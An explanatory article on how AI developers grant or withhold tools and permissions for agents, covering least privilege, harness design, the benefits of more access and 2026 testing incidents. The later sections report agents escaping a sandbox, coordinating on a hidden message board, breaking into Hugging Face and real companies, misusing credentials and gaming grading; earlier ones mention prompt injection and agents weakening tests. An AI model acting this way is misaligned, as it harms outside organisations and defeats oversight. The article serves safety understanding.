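# How AI developers decide which tools an AI system may use

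## What does it mean to give an AI system a tool, or to withhold one?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. On its own it can explain how to send an email or delete a file, but it can't do either. For that it needs a tool, which is software or a service that the model can call to read, compute or act, such as a command line (a window for typing commands to a computer), a web browser or a payment service. AI systems now use tools to write and test software, search the web and manage people's calendars, often with little supervision.

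The access that lets an AI system do useful work also lets it do harm, through its own mistake, an attacker's interference or a goal its developers never intended. So AI developers, and the companies that build products on their models, have to decide what each system may access. This is a separate decision from who may use a model. For example, a company can let every employee use a model without giving the model access to the payroll system.

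### How a model becomes an agent

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. A test is a short program that checks whether another piece of code gives the right result, and this one has started to report an error.

A harness is a program that runs the model in a loop, passes it information and carries out its tool calls. It sends the model the programmer's request along with a list of tools, giving each tool's name, purpose and inputs. The model replies with a short structured text that names a tool and fills in the inputs, such as the command that runs the test. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The model's input now includes the error message, so it may reply with a request to open the file where the error arose. This continues until the model replies without a tool call, for example with a message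 that the test now passes.

A model in such a loop is an agent. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, likewise do not count a system without the loop as an agent. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, one user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user, according to Bolin (2026) in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

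*How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, states that "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a request, which another program may or may not execute. All control over tools depends on this fact. Giving a model a tool means describing the tool in the model's input and executing the requests that come back. Withholding a tool means leaving out the code that would execute requests for it, so that they have no effect.

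Telling a model not to use a tool is a much weaker measure than withholding the tool. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and three similar systems. These agents usually keep some of their security rules in text files that become part of the model's input, and later text in the same conversation can override them. Codex backs its written rule with a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach. Its harness describes the sandbox to the model, but the limits apply even if the model ignores the description.

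Who can refuse a model's request to use a tool depends on where the tool runs. Most tools run inside the programmer's own application, which can inspect every call. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the model may do several searches before the application receives anything. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that comes with the product. Tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits, because they remain outside the sandbox even when a user adds them to a sandboxed agent.

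### The kinds of access that matter

Counting tools is a poor way to measure what an agent can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared in public collections between November 2024 and February 2026. Many of these do the same thing, and some do a dozen things. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, therefore sorts agents by the actions they can take. Its example is a connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. This one tool lets an agent read other people's proposed changes and submit its own. A command line allows even more, since it can start any program on the machine.

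The following kinds of access increase a system's capabilities the most. The list draws on Khoo and colleagues and adds a few resources, such as computing power and time, that people may overlook because they don't think of them as tools.

- Code execution lets an agent write a program, run it and learn from the result.
- Access to files and data lets it work on real documents and databases, and also alter or leak them.
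- The internet supplies current information. It also brings in text from strangers and provides a route for sending data out.
- Credentials are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a service that the holder may use it. An agent that handles someone's email needs that person's credentials or something equivalent.
- Memory carries notes from one session to the next, including any false or malicious ones.
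- Money lets an agent buy, book and commit its user to agreements with other people.
- A larger computing budget pays for bigger experiments, or for more copies of the agent working at once.
- Longer running time allows longer chains of steps. OpenClaw-style agents wait in an endless loop and can start work on a timer, with no message from the user.
- Subagents, which an agent starts and directs itself, multiply the work it can do. Surapani and colleagues warn that subagents may have their own memories and credentials, which makes it harder to keep track of whose authority they use.
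- Power over its own settings, permissions or training lets an agent change what it is and what it may do. Pirch and colleagues describe agents that install new skills from an online marketplace or rewrite their own code. An agent that works on AI research may also edit the code that trains its successor.

The last item deserves extra caution because an agent that controls its own permissions can grant itself everything else on the list.

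### Capability, affordance, permission and deployment context

A very capable model with no tools may be safer than a mediocre one with access to a bank's accounts. To discuss such cases, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish several things that people tend to confuse. They write about how humans might lose control of AI systems, but their terms apply equally well to everyday failures.

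A capability is something the system can do under ideal conditions, with good prompting and ample resources. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings that lets it affect the world. A permission is an authorisation to use a capability through an affordance. In one example, a system has access to a social media site and can read posts there, but has no permission to publish any. A system may also have permission to publish but be unable to use it because it cannot reach the site.

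The remaining term that Stix and colleagues define is deployment context, which means the intended use together with the environment. A military might use one AI system to transcribe old documents in an archive and another to help select targets, but only the second is in what they call a high-stakes context. A malfunction there does more damage, even if it is no more likely, and in a complex setting with little time to respond, it can spread before anyone steps in.

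This is why the same model presents a different risk in each setting, even though its capabilities don't change. If a model writes persuasive messages well, an email account lets it send them to thousands of people instead of only showing them to its user. Tools for creating cloud accounts and managing credentials let it rent computers for itself or raise its own privileges.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on these outer factors because a developer can already list what a system can reach. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let a system escape human control, or at what level. This reasoning seems right, but capability still matters, since a limit that holds against one model may fail against a stronger one. Stix and colleagues accept that future systems might persuade people to grant more access or find a way around the limits.

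The vocabulary is not settled. Khoo and colleagues use "capability" for an action that a system can carry out with the tools it has, so a web browser adds a capability. In Apollo's terms, it adds an affordance. The distinction between an affordance and a permission can also be unclear. A key that opens a database for reading only could count as a narrow affordance or a limited permission. In practice, it matters whether anything besides the model's obedience enforces the limit. An agent whose key also allows writing has the affordance to write, even if its instructions limit it to reading.

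### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

The usual rule for granting permissions is much older than AI agents. In 1975, the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder named it least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this rule, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. A program that prints documents doesn't need the password file, and if it can't open that file, a bug in the program or an attacker who takes it over can't expose the passwords.

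Organisations have never followed the rule closely, even for people and ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated jobs on GitHub had more access than they needed. This excess persists partly because most of it goes unused.

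The person who grants an agent access does not know in advance what the job will involve. A programmer can say which files an ordinary program will open, but an agent receives a goal and chooses its steps as it learns more. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that different routes to the same goal call for different permissions. For example, an assistant preparing a report could process the records on its own machine or send them to an outside service, which would disclose them to another company. The cause of a failing test may also be in a folder that nobody thought to include, in which case narrow access stops the work. Broader access would avoid this but leave the agent with permissions it never needed.

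Agents also tend to get access to everything their user can access. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code repository open to the user. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools, so a narrower token would be enough. But the user then asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the request after that may concern a different repository.

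Surapani and colleagues observe that in an agent, the user asks for the task, the model picks the action, the harness may hold the credential, and a separate service receives the request. A valid credential doesn't show whether the user wanted this particular action, so the service cannot easily catch the mismatch. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a go-between uses authority that the person behind the request may not have for that purpose.

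Checking permissions one at a time can also miss dangers. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another party's access to it. Models also do not reliably choose the narrowest tool available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

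Agents could make the rule easier to follow in one respect. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), companies give people access by role because nobody could reissue a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a new set of permissions each time, and an agent cannot misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it becomes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adopts a similar standard, under which an agent's access should follow its current task and any extension should need explicit authorisation. The weak point is the estimate of what a task needs, since Parkinson and colleagues note that it can be too narrow or too broad.

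### The failing test at four levels of access

In read-only mode, the lowest level of access in OpenAI's Codex, the agent can read the project's files but must get approval before it edits a file or runs a command. It can compare the test with the code, suggest a likely cause and write out a correction for the programmer to apply, but it cannot try the correction out without approval. Even reading carries some risk, because the harness sends what it reads to the model's servers, including any passwords in the files. OpenAI's *Permissions*, the manual page for these settings, includes a rule that blocks access to the files where programmers often keep such secrets.

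In its usual mode on a programmer's own machine, Codex lets the agent edit one folder and run routine commands there. This makes the loop useful, because the agent can change a line, run the test, get a new error and change something else. It may also break code that worked, or make the test pass by weakening it. The programmer can review the changes and restore the old version as long as the damage stays in the folder, but a bad change takes effect elsewhere once the programmer ships the code. By default, Codex also keeps its settings folder read-only, which prevents the agent from loosening its own limits during a repair.

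Suppose next that the test fails because an outside software library has changed. With internet access, the agent can look up the change and download a version that works. But it can also encounter a prompt injection, which is text in a web page or file that redirects an agent from its user's task, and it can send the company's code to any site it can reach. OpenAI leaves network access off by default in this mode and labels it an elevated risk. *Running Codex safely* describes OpenAI's policy for its own staff's use of the agent, which allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

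At the highest level the agent holds production credentials, the keys to the live systems that customers use. A programmer might hand them over because the test fails only on data from the real database. The programmer might also expose them without noticing, because Codex has a full-access mode that removes the limits on files and networks, which puts any production key stored on the machine within the agent's reach. With such a key the agent may be able to change or delete customers' records, and restoring last week's code will not undo that. The rules about folders help little here, because they govern files on the programmer's machine, while the service that accepts the key determines what the key can do. Few failing tests require a production key, so under least privilege the programmer would withhold it and copy the few relevant records into the project folder, without the customers'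 names.

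## How much do models and their users gain from wider access?

In the failing-test example, each new level of access let the agent do more of the repair. To measure the benefit of access more generally, researchers keep the model the same and change what surrounds it, such as its tools, memory or computing budget. If they changed the model as well, they couldn't tell which change had improved the score.

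In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques that developers add after a model's original training, including tools, better prompts and harnesses. For each technique, they estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to give the same improvement. A technique that helps as much as using five times the computing power in training has a "compute-equivalent gain" of five. Most of the techniques scored above five and some above 20, and any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. The models in that survey are long out of date, so newer experiments are a better guide to what access adds now.

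### What tools and memory add to the same model

The largest gain probably comes from having any tool at all. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five common parts of an agent: tools, a working memory, and instructions to plan, to reason in a set format and to review its own work. The main model, a small open one called Llama-3.1-8B, answered questions that require several linked facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, combinations with tools scored 0.204 on average and those without scored 0.043.

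Liu also calculated each part's Shapley value, the average amount it adds across all possible orders of assembling the agent. Tools made up 70% of the total effect, counting both gains and losses.

Tools also let models do some tasks that they could not accomplish with knowledge alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, gives an example from genetic engineering in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Given web search and biology software, models could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, even when the instructions did not specify the sequences or where to find them. They still struggled to put the whole design together.

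Most coding agents already have a command line, so their developers need to know how much further additions help. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with a harness whose only tool was a plain command line and let an AI agent rewrite the harness over ten rounds. The same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, did the tasks throughout, and its success rate on the 89 problems of Terminal-Bench 2, a public test of command-line work, rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

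Lin and colleagues then added each new part to the original harness by itself. The parts were a long-term memory, a better command-line tool, middleware, and a new system prompt. Middleware is code that runs between the model and its tools, used here mainly to force a final check. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions at the start of the model's input.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
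|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 51.7% |
| Original + new memory | 75.3% | 63.3% |
| Original + new tool | 73.0% | 46.7% |
| Original + new middleware | 71.9% | 50.0% |
| Original + new system prompt | 67.4% | 46.7% |
| All new parts | 77.0% | 53.3% |

The memory alone added 5.6 points and the tool alone 3.3, while the new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, cites this experiment to support its emphasis on tools, middleware and memory.

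These differences are small. Each task is worth about 1.1 points, so the tool gained about three tasks and the system prompt lost two. The original harness already had a command line, so the 3.3-point gain measures the value of a better tool, one that shows the agent hints from nearby files, rather than the value of a first tool.

The memory also had the advantage that its lessons came from earlier attempts at the same 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems not used in the rewriting, the complete new harness scored 75.6% against the original's 75.2%, but used 12% fewer tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Three models from other developers started with lower scores on Terminal-Bench 2 and gained between 5.1 and 10.1 points on it with the same harness. A better harness may therefore help most when a model does not yet score near the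 top of a test.

AISI's past results on SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which that set was drawn, support the same conclusion. In late 2024, the best harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI can't tell whether newer models need less help or the test has become too easy to show a difference.

Barbaste and colleagues also describe Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines whose only tool is a command line. Its reported results on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of products a thousand times larger. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and dates, but it suggests that the command line provides most of the benefit. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit an agent, because the command line is also one of the broadest tools to grant.

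Some improvements need no new access. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents often saved their changes in a way that left the final submission empty. Adding one check before submission raised an agent's pass rate by over 2%.

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) changed one instruction so that the agent would stop and report when it ran into difficulty, and a script then told it to continue. With the same model and tools, average scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover, rose by 1.4 to 7.3 points. Scores on Terminal-Bench hardly changed. The agent also used more tokens in the games, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. Even so, the agent had evidently not been making full use of the tools it already had.

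### When additions get in each other's way

Several additions together can gain less than the sum of their separate gains. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the three helpful parts gained a total of 11.1 points when tested one at a time, but all the new parts together gained only 7.3. On the hard tasks, the memory alone scored 63.3%, while the complete harness scored 53.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to several parts all prompting the agent to recheck its work, which used up its limited number of steps.

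Liu found a stronger version of this effect. On the linked-facts questions, the small Llama model scored 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five parts, averaged over ten repetitions. On school mathematics problems, the best combination, which had three parts, solved 43%, while all five solved 24%.

This finding probably applies more to small models than to agents in general. Most of Liu's parts are extra instructions, which a weak model may struggle to follow all at once. In a single run with a Llama model about nine times larger, the best combination's lead over the full set on the linked-facts questions was 19%, down from 32% with the smaller model. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the lead disappeared. But the four other parts also added almost nothing to Haiku's results with tools.

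On long tasks, additions can still help a strong model a lot. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten hours to train a small language model that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. They measured how much of the gap the agent closed between that model and the finished version released by its developer.

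The agent closed 48.6% of the gap with its ordinary setup and 75.1% when it also had a journal of its experiments, a library of training know-how and a second agent that assessed its results. Removing any one of these additions lowered the figure, and removing the second agent lowered it most, to 56.8%. The agent with all three additions also used between 1.8 and 9.2 times as many tokens, which may explain part of the improvement.

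Memory can also hurt performance. Rodionov let agents practise on seven tutorial mazes before a harder one, and the practice lowered the scores of agents running on GPT-5.5. Practice helped agents running on the newer GPT-5.6-sol at one of two settings and had small, mixed effects at the other.

Equipment can also make the same job more expensive. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested seven harnesses on the same GitHub job, which included finding an issue, applying a supplied fix and proposing the change. Five of the harnesses can load catalogues of tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for outside services to offer tools to agents. The other two cannot and work through the command line.

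These two finished every run. They were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five, even when all seven used only the command line. One small model completed the job under every harness it ran in, but the cost varied by a factor of 139. This was a single, well-defined job, so a catalogue may still help with others.

### What a larger computing budget adds

An agent with a larger token budget can try more approaches and correct more mistakes. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), performance on software tasks rose by about 25% when the limit went from one million tokens to ten million. AISI doesn't say whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. An agent that had solved 50 out of 100 tasks would now solve about 62 if the increase is relative, and about 75 if it is in percentage points.

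The technical paper on the same research, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), does not resolve the ambiguity. Its tables use percent signs for gains that it describes as percentage points. The second reading is therefore plausible, but it would be unwise to quote the figure as 25 points.

McFadyen and colleagues also give much smaller gains for the same software benchmarks, 1.3 points on Terminal-Bench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro. They measure these gains from the most generous limits in common use, which they estimate at about 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, rather than from one million. Both sets of figures can be right if most of the improvement comes in the first few million tokens. Developers can then expect a clear gain from relaxing a tight limit but little from relaxing one that is already generous.

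The benefit also varies by subject. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from one million to ten million tokens added 11.7 points on average, although the test used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, the gain was similar, at 11.9 points between 64,000 and five million tokens. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, the gain was 0.3 points.

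AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A comparison by McFadyen and colleagues supports this. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the model learned after each one whether its answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. An agent that is allowed to run a project's tests gets this kind of feedback constantly, so permission to run code probably makes a larger computing budget more valuable.

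Developers can also divide the budget among several copies of an agent. Splitting it among ten independent attempts raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on SWE-Bench Pro only from 67.3% to 70.1%. These figures count a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded, so someone would still have to pick the successful attempt. Some of the newest models did slightly worse on FrontierMath with a divided budget, because they made better use of one long attempt.

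The case for large token budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes a study with the security company Irregular in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size took twice as many extra tokens as the one before. An average attempt with the 50-million limit still cost only about $10.

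AISI and Irregular calculated the cost per success (the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed) and found that it falls at first as the computing budget grows, then rises. It rises because the extra tokens go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake or are pursuing an approach that won't work.

Lim and colleagues saw this in their training experiment. On competition mathematics, the hardest of their three subjects, about 14 million extra tokens brought one more correct answer, which could easily be chance. The agent kept adjusting its first approach and did not try another. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions for small improvements and none of the 21 that called for a different strategy. When a person told it partway through to switch, its final score was up to 17.4 points higher than when it continued on its own with the same remaining budget.

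### Do people get more done?

Higher test scores don't necessarily mean that people accomplish more. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted its coding agent's automatic approval mode merged (accepted) about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In this mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

This is weak evidence that the mode caused the increase, because customers chose whether to use it. Programmers who turn it on are probably more enthusiastic about AI and more experienced with it than those who don't. They may also work on projects with good automated tests, where it is safer to leave an agent alone. They might have merged more pull requests even without it.

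Comparing the same people before and after they adopt the mode would remove some of these differences, but they may adopt it just as a busy project begins or a better model arrives. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of useful work, since one large change can be split into five small ones. A better test would be to offer the mode to a random half of the teams that want it.

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on AI assistance as a whole. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Programmers randomly assigned to receive an early coding assistant completed about 26% more pull requests, with a wide margin of error. That assistant only suggested code as people typed, so a gain of this size evidently does not require an agent with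 broad permissions.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, found the opposite in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

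METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI had begun to help. Programmers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the data unreliable because many participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This self-selection probably made the benefit look too small, the opposite of its likely effect on Anthropic's figure.

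All these experiments compare using AI with not using it. None varies how much the AI can access, so they cannot show what automatic approval or internet access adds for someone who already uses an agent.

A few experiments measure what an agent loses under tighter limits. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks tool calls that would use it in ways a set policy forbids. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated chores such as handling email and booking travel, an agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. Losing seven percentage points seems reasonable in return for protection against many prompt injections, at least for an agent that handles private data.

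How much a restriction hurts performance depends on whether the task needs what was removed. The score of Liu's small model fell by about four fifths when all its tools were taken away, while the harnesses that could not load tool catalogues still finished every run of the GitHub job. Neither experiment covers the varied work of a real company, where nobody knows in advance which permission the next task will need.

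### Testing a model with the tools it will have

Developers and governments test models partly to decide whether they are safe to release. If the tested model lacks tools, memory or computing power that it will have in use, the test measures a weaker system, and a reassuring result may be weak evidence that the product is safe. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, that performance is a property of the model and its harness together. The same should be true of dangerous abilities.

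The computing limit alone can change a test's conclusion. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at ten million would have suggested that models could not carry out the attack. AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, for the leading models to complete it four times out of five. That estimate rises from about two hours to 14 when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

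Readers of published benchmark scores often cannot tell whether a token limit applied. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources of such scores, including developers' own reports, and 42 did not state one.

Additions can interfere with one another, so giving the model everything at once may not show the most it can do. A tester who wants to know that has to try several combinations, with enough computing power for the scores to level off, and allow for equipment that does not exist yet. Lin and colleagues' ten rounds of harness changes took about 32 hours, so a released model can gain several points on some kinds of task within two days without anyone changing the model itself.

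## What has gone wrong when models had more access than they needed?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during tests meant to measure their hacking skills. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed such cases within two weeks of one another. Smaller accidents had already happened during everyday work. Tighter limits on access would have prevented much of this, though how much depends partly on why the agents acted as they did.

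### Four causes of harmful actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

- In an overeager action, the agent understands the user's goal but takes a step that the user did not authorise, such as using a credential it happened to find.
- In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. For example, it may take a shared database for a test copy.
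- A prompt injection turns the agent towards an attacker's goal.
- A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project's code) from a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, an agent tried to change the structure of a production database.

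Anthropic classifies all three as overeager, but the deleted branches could just as well be an honest mistake, since the agent misunderstood the request. Another entry is equally hard to classify, in which a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague. In both cases the agent guessed at what its instructions left out and acted without asking.

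Tighter access works the same way against either cause. If the agent's key had not allowed deletions on the shared server, the branches would have survived. An agent that could not read the engineer's token could not have uploaded it, and one without a production key could not have tried to alter the production database. But this only works when the task doesn't need the permission. An agent that has to delete old branches from the server needs permission to delete branches, so it can still delete the wrong ones.

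Narrow access also limits the harm from a prompt injection. On misalignment, Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. The testing incidents of 2026 made misalignment harder to define.

Most of those incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises or similar tests, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a piece of secret text, the flag. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop a released model from helping with cyberattacks, to see what the model can do without them. The model has instructions to attack something, and the limits on its access are supposed to keep the attack inside the exercise.

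### OpenAI's sandbox was meant to be sealed

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems, some of which may have no known solution. The models worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could install software from an internal server that could reach the internet to download packages.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began using the server, their one permitted connection, to leave files for one another in May, although they were supposed to work separately. They also found flaws in the server that let them reach the internet through it, and shared the discovery through these files.

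An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled the next warning did not know how significant it was. On July 4 the agents' heavy traffic made the server unusable. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents had a new board.

Over the next few days, the agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents on the message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

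Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and OpenAI connected the alarm to the break-in the next day. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The agents were trying to pass the test by cheating. The test included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the problems that came up on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right flag, but they had read online that the grading also checked how an agent found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's own version of the test did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores.

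This looks like overeagerness on a very large scale, since the agents began with the task they were given. But some recorded doubts about whether they were authorised and went ahead anyway, and others stopped working on their own problems to help what they called the swarm. One agent paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go. That resembles a prompt injection, except that the instruction came from another agent rather than an attacker. Other agents refused to take part. OpenAI calls the overall behaviour misaligned.

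If the sandbox had come with the necessary software installed and had no link to a shared server, the agents could not have escaped this way and would have had no message board. They might still have escaped another way. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. Any sandbox may contain unknown flaws, and stronger models will be better at finding them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case, disclosed a day earlier, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

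Tighter access would also not have changed the impossible problems the agents faced or their tendency to keep trying. The rest of the setup mattered a great deal. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which had not been running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

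### Anthropic's partner left an environment open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by the next day it had found three incidents. A fourth was discovered in August.

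In all four, Claude worked in an environment built by the security company Irregular. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | Runs | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data | Continued in all four runs |
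| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | Continued, reasoning that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not studied this closely by September |

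Anthropic considered the attack by Opus 4.7 the most serious of the three incidents in its effects. None of the incidents had set off an alarm, and the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could initially reach had not noticed anything.

The fourth incident happened even earlier, in January. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs with internet access, which the company found only while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cyber testing, and found no further cases as serious as these.

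Tighter access would have worked best here. The connection was already open, so the models did not have to break out of anything, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been isolated as intended. Someone could have found the mistake by checking the connection before each test. Closing the connection would have protected the companies, but Anthropic would not have learned how far its models would go.

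### How Anthropic changed its explanation

On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, so it had some reason to treat real systems as parts of the exercise. Of the four causes, the main one here was an honest mistake. Anthropic also found it hopeful that its newest model, the internal research model, was the one that stopped.

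A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security, but also to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

The change rests mainly on experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through its original run, altered the evidence it saw and watched what it did next. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown single tool results from the incident without the rest of the conversation, they were much more likely to take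 the results as signs of a real system.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised the company as real but assumed that the attack was allowed. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck, which makes the July account much less encouraging.

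Anthropic now calls the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and treats both as forms of misalignment. Its older list of four causes used that word more narrowly, for a model with a goal of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence. Under the older definitions, much of the recklessness would count as extreme overeagerness.

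Whether to call this an honest mistake matters mainly because it affects how to prevent it. If it was one, accurate information about their surroundings would have been enough to stop the models. That might have been true of Opus 4.7, but the experiments suggest that Mythos 5 needed much stronger evidence to stop than a careful person would. The reruns are good evidence for this because they changed the information but kept the model the same. Anthropic's attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak support.

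Anthropic also rebuilt parts of the scenario as a simulation and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The successors did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the lower figure is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

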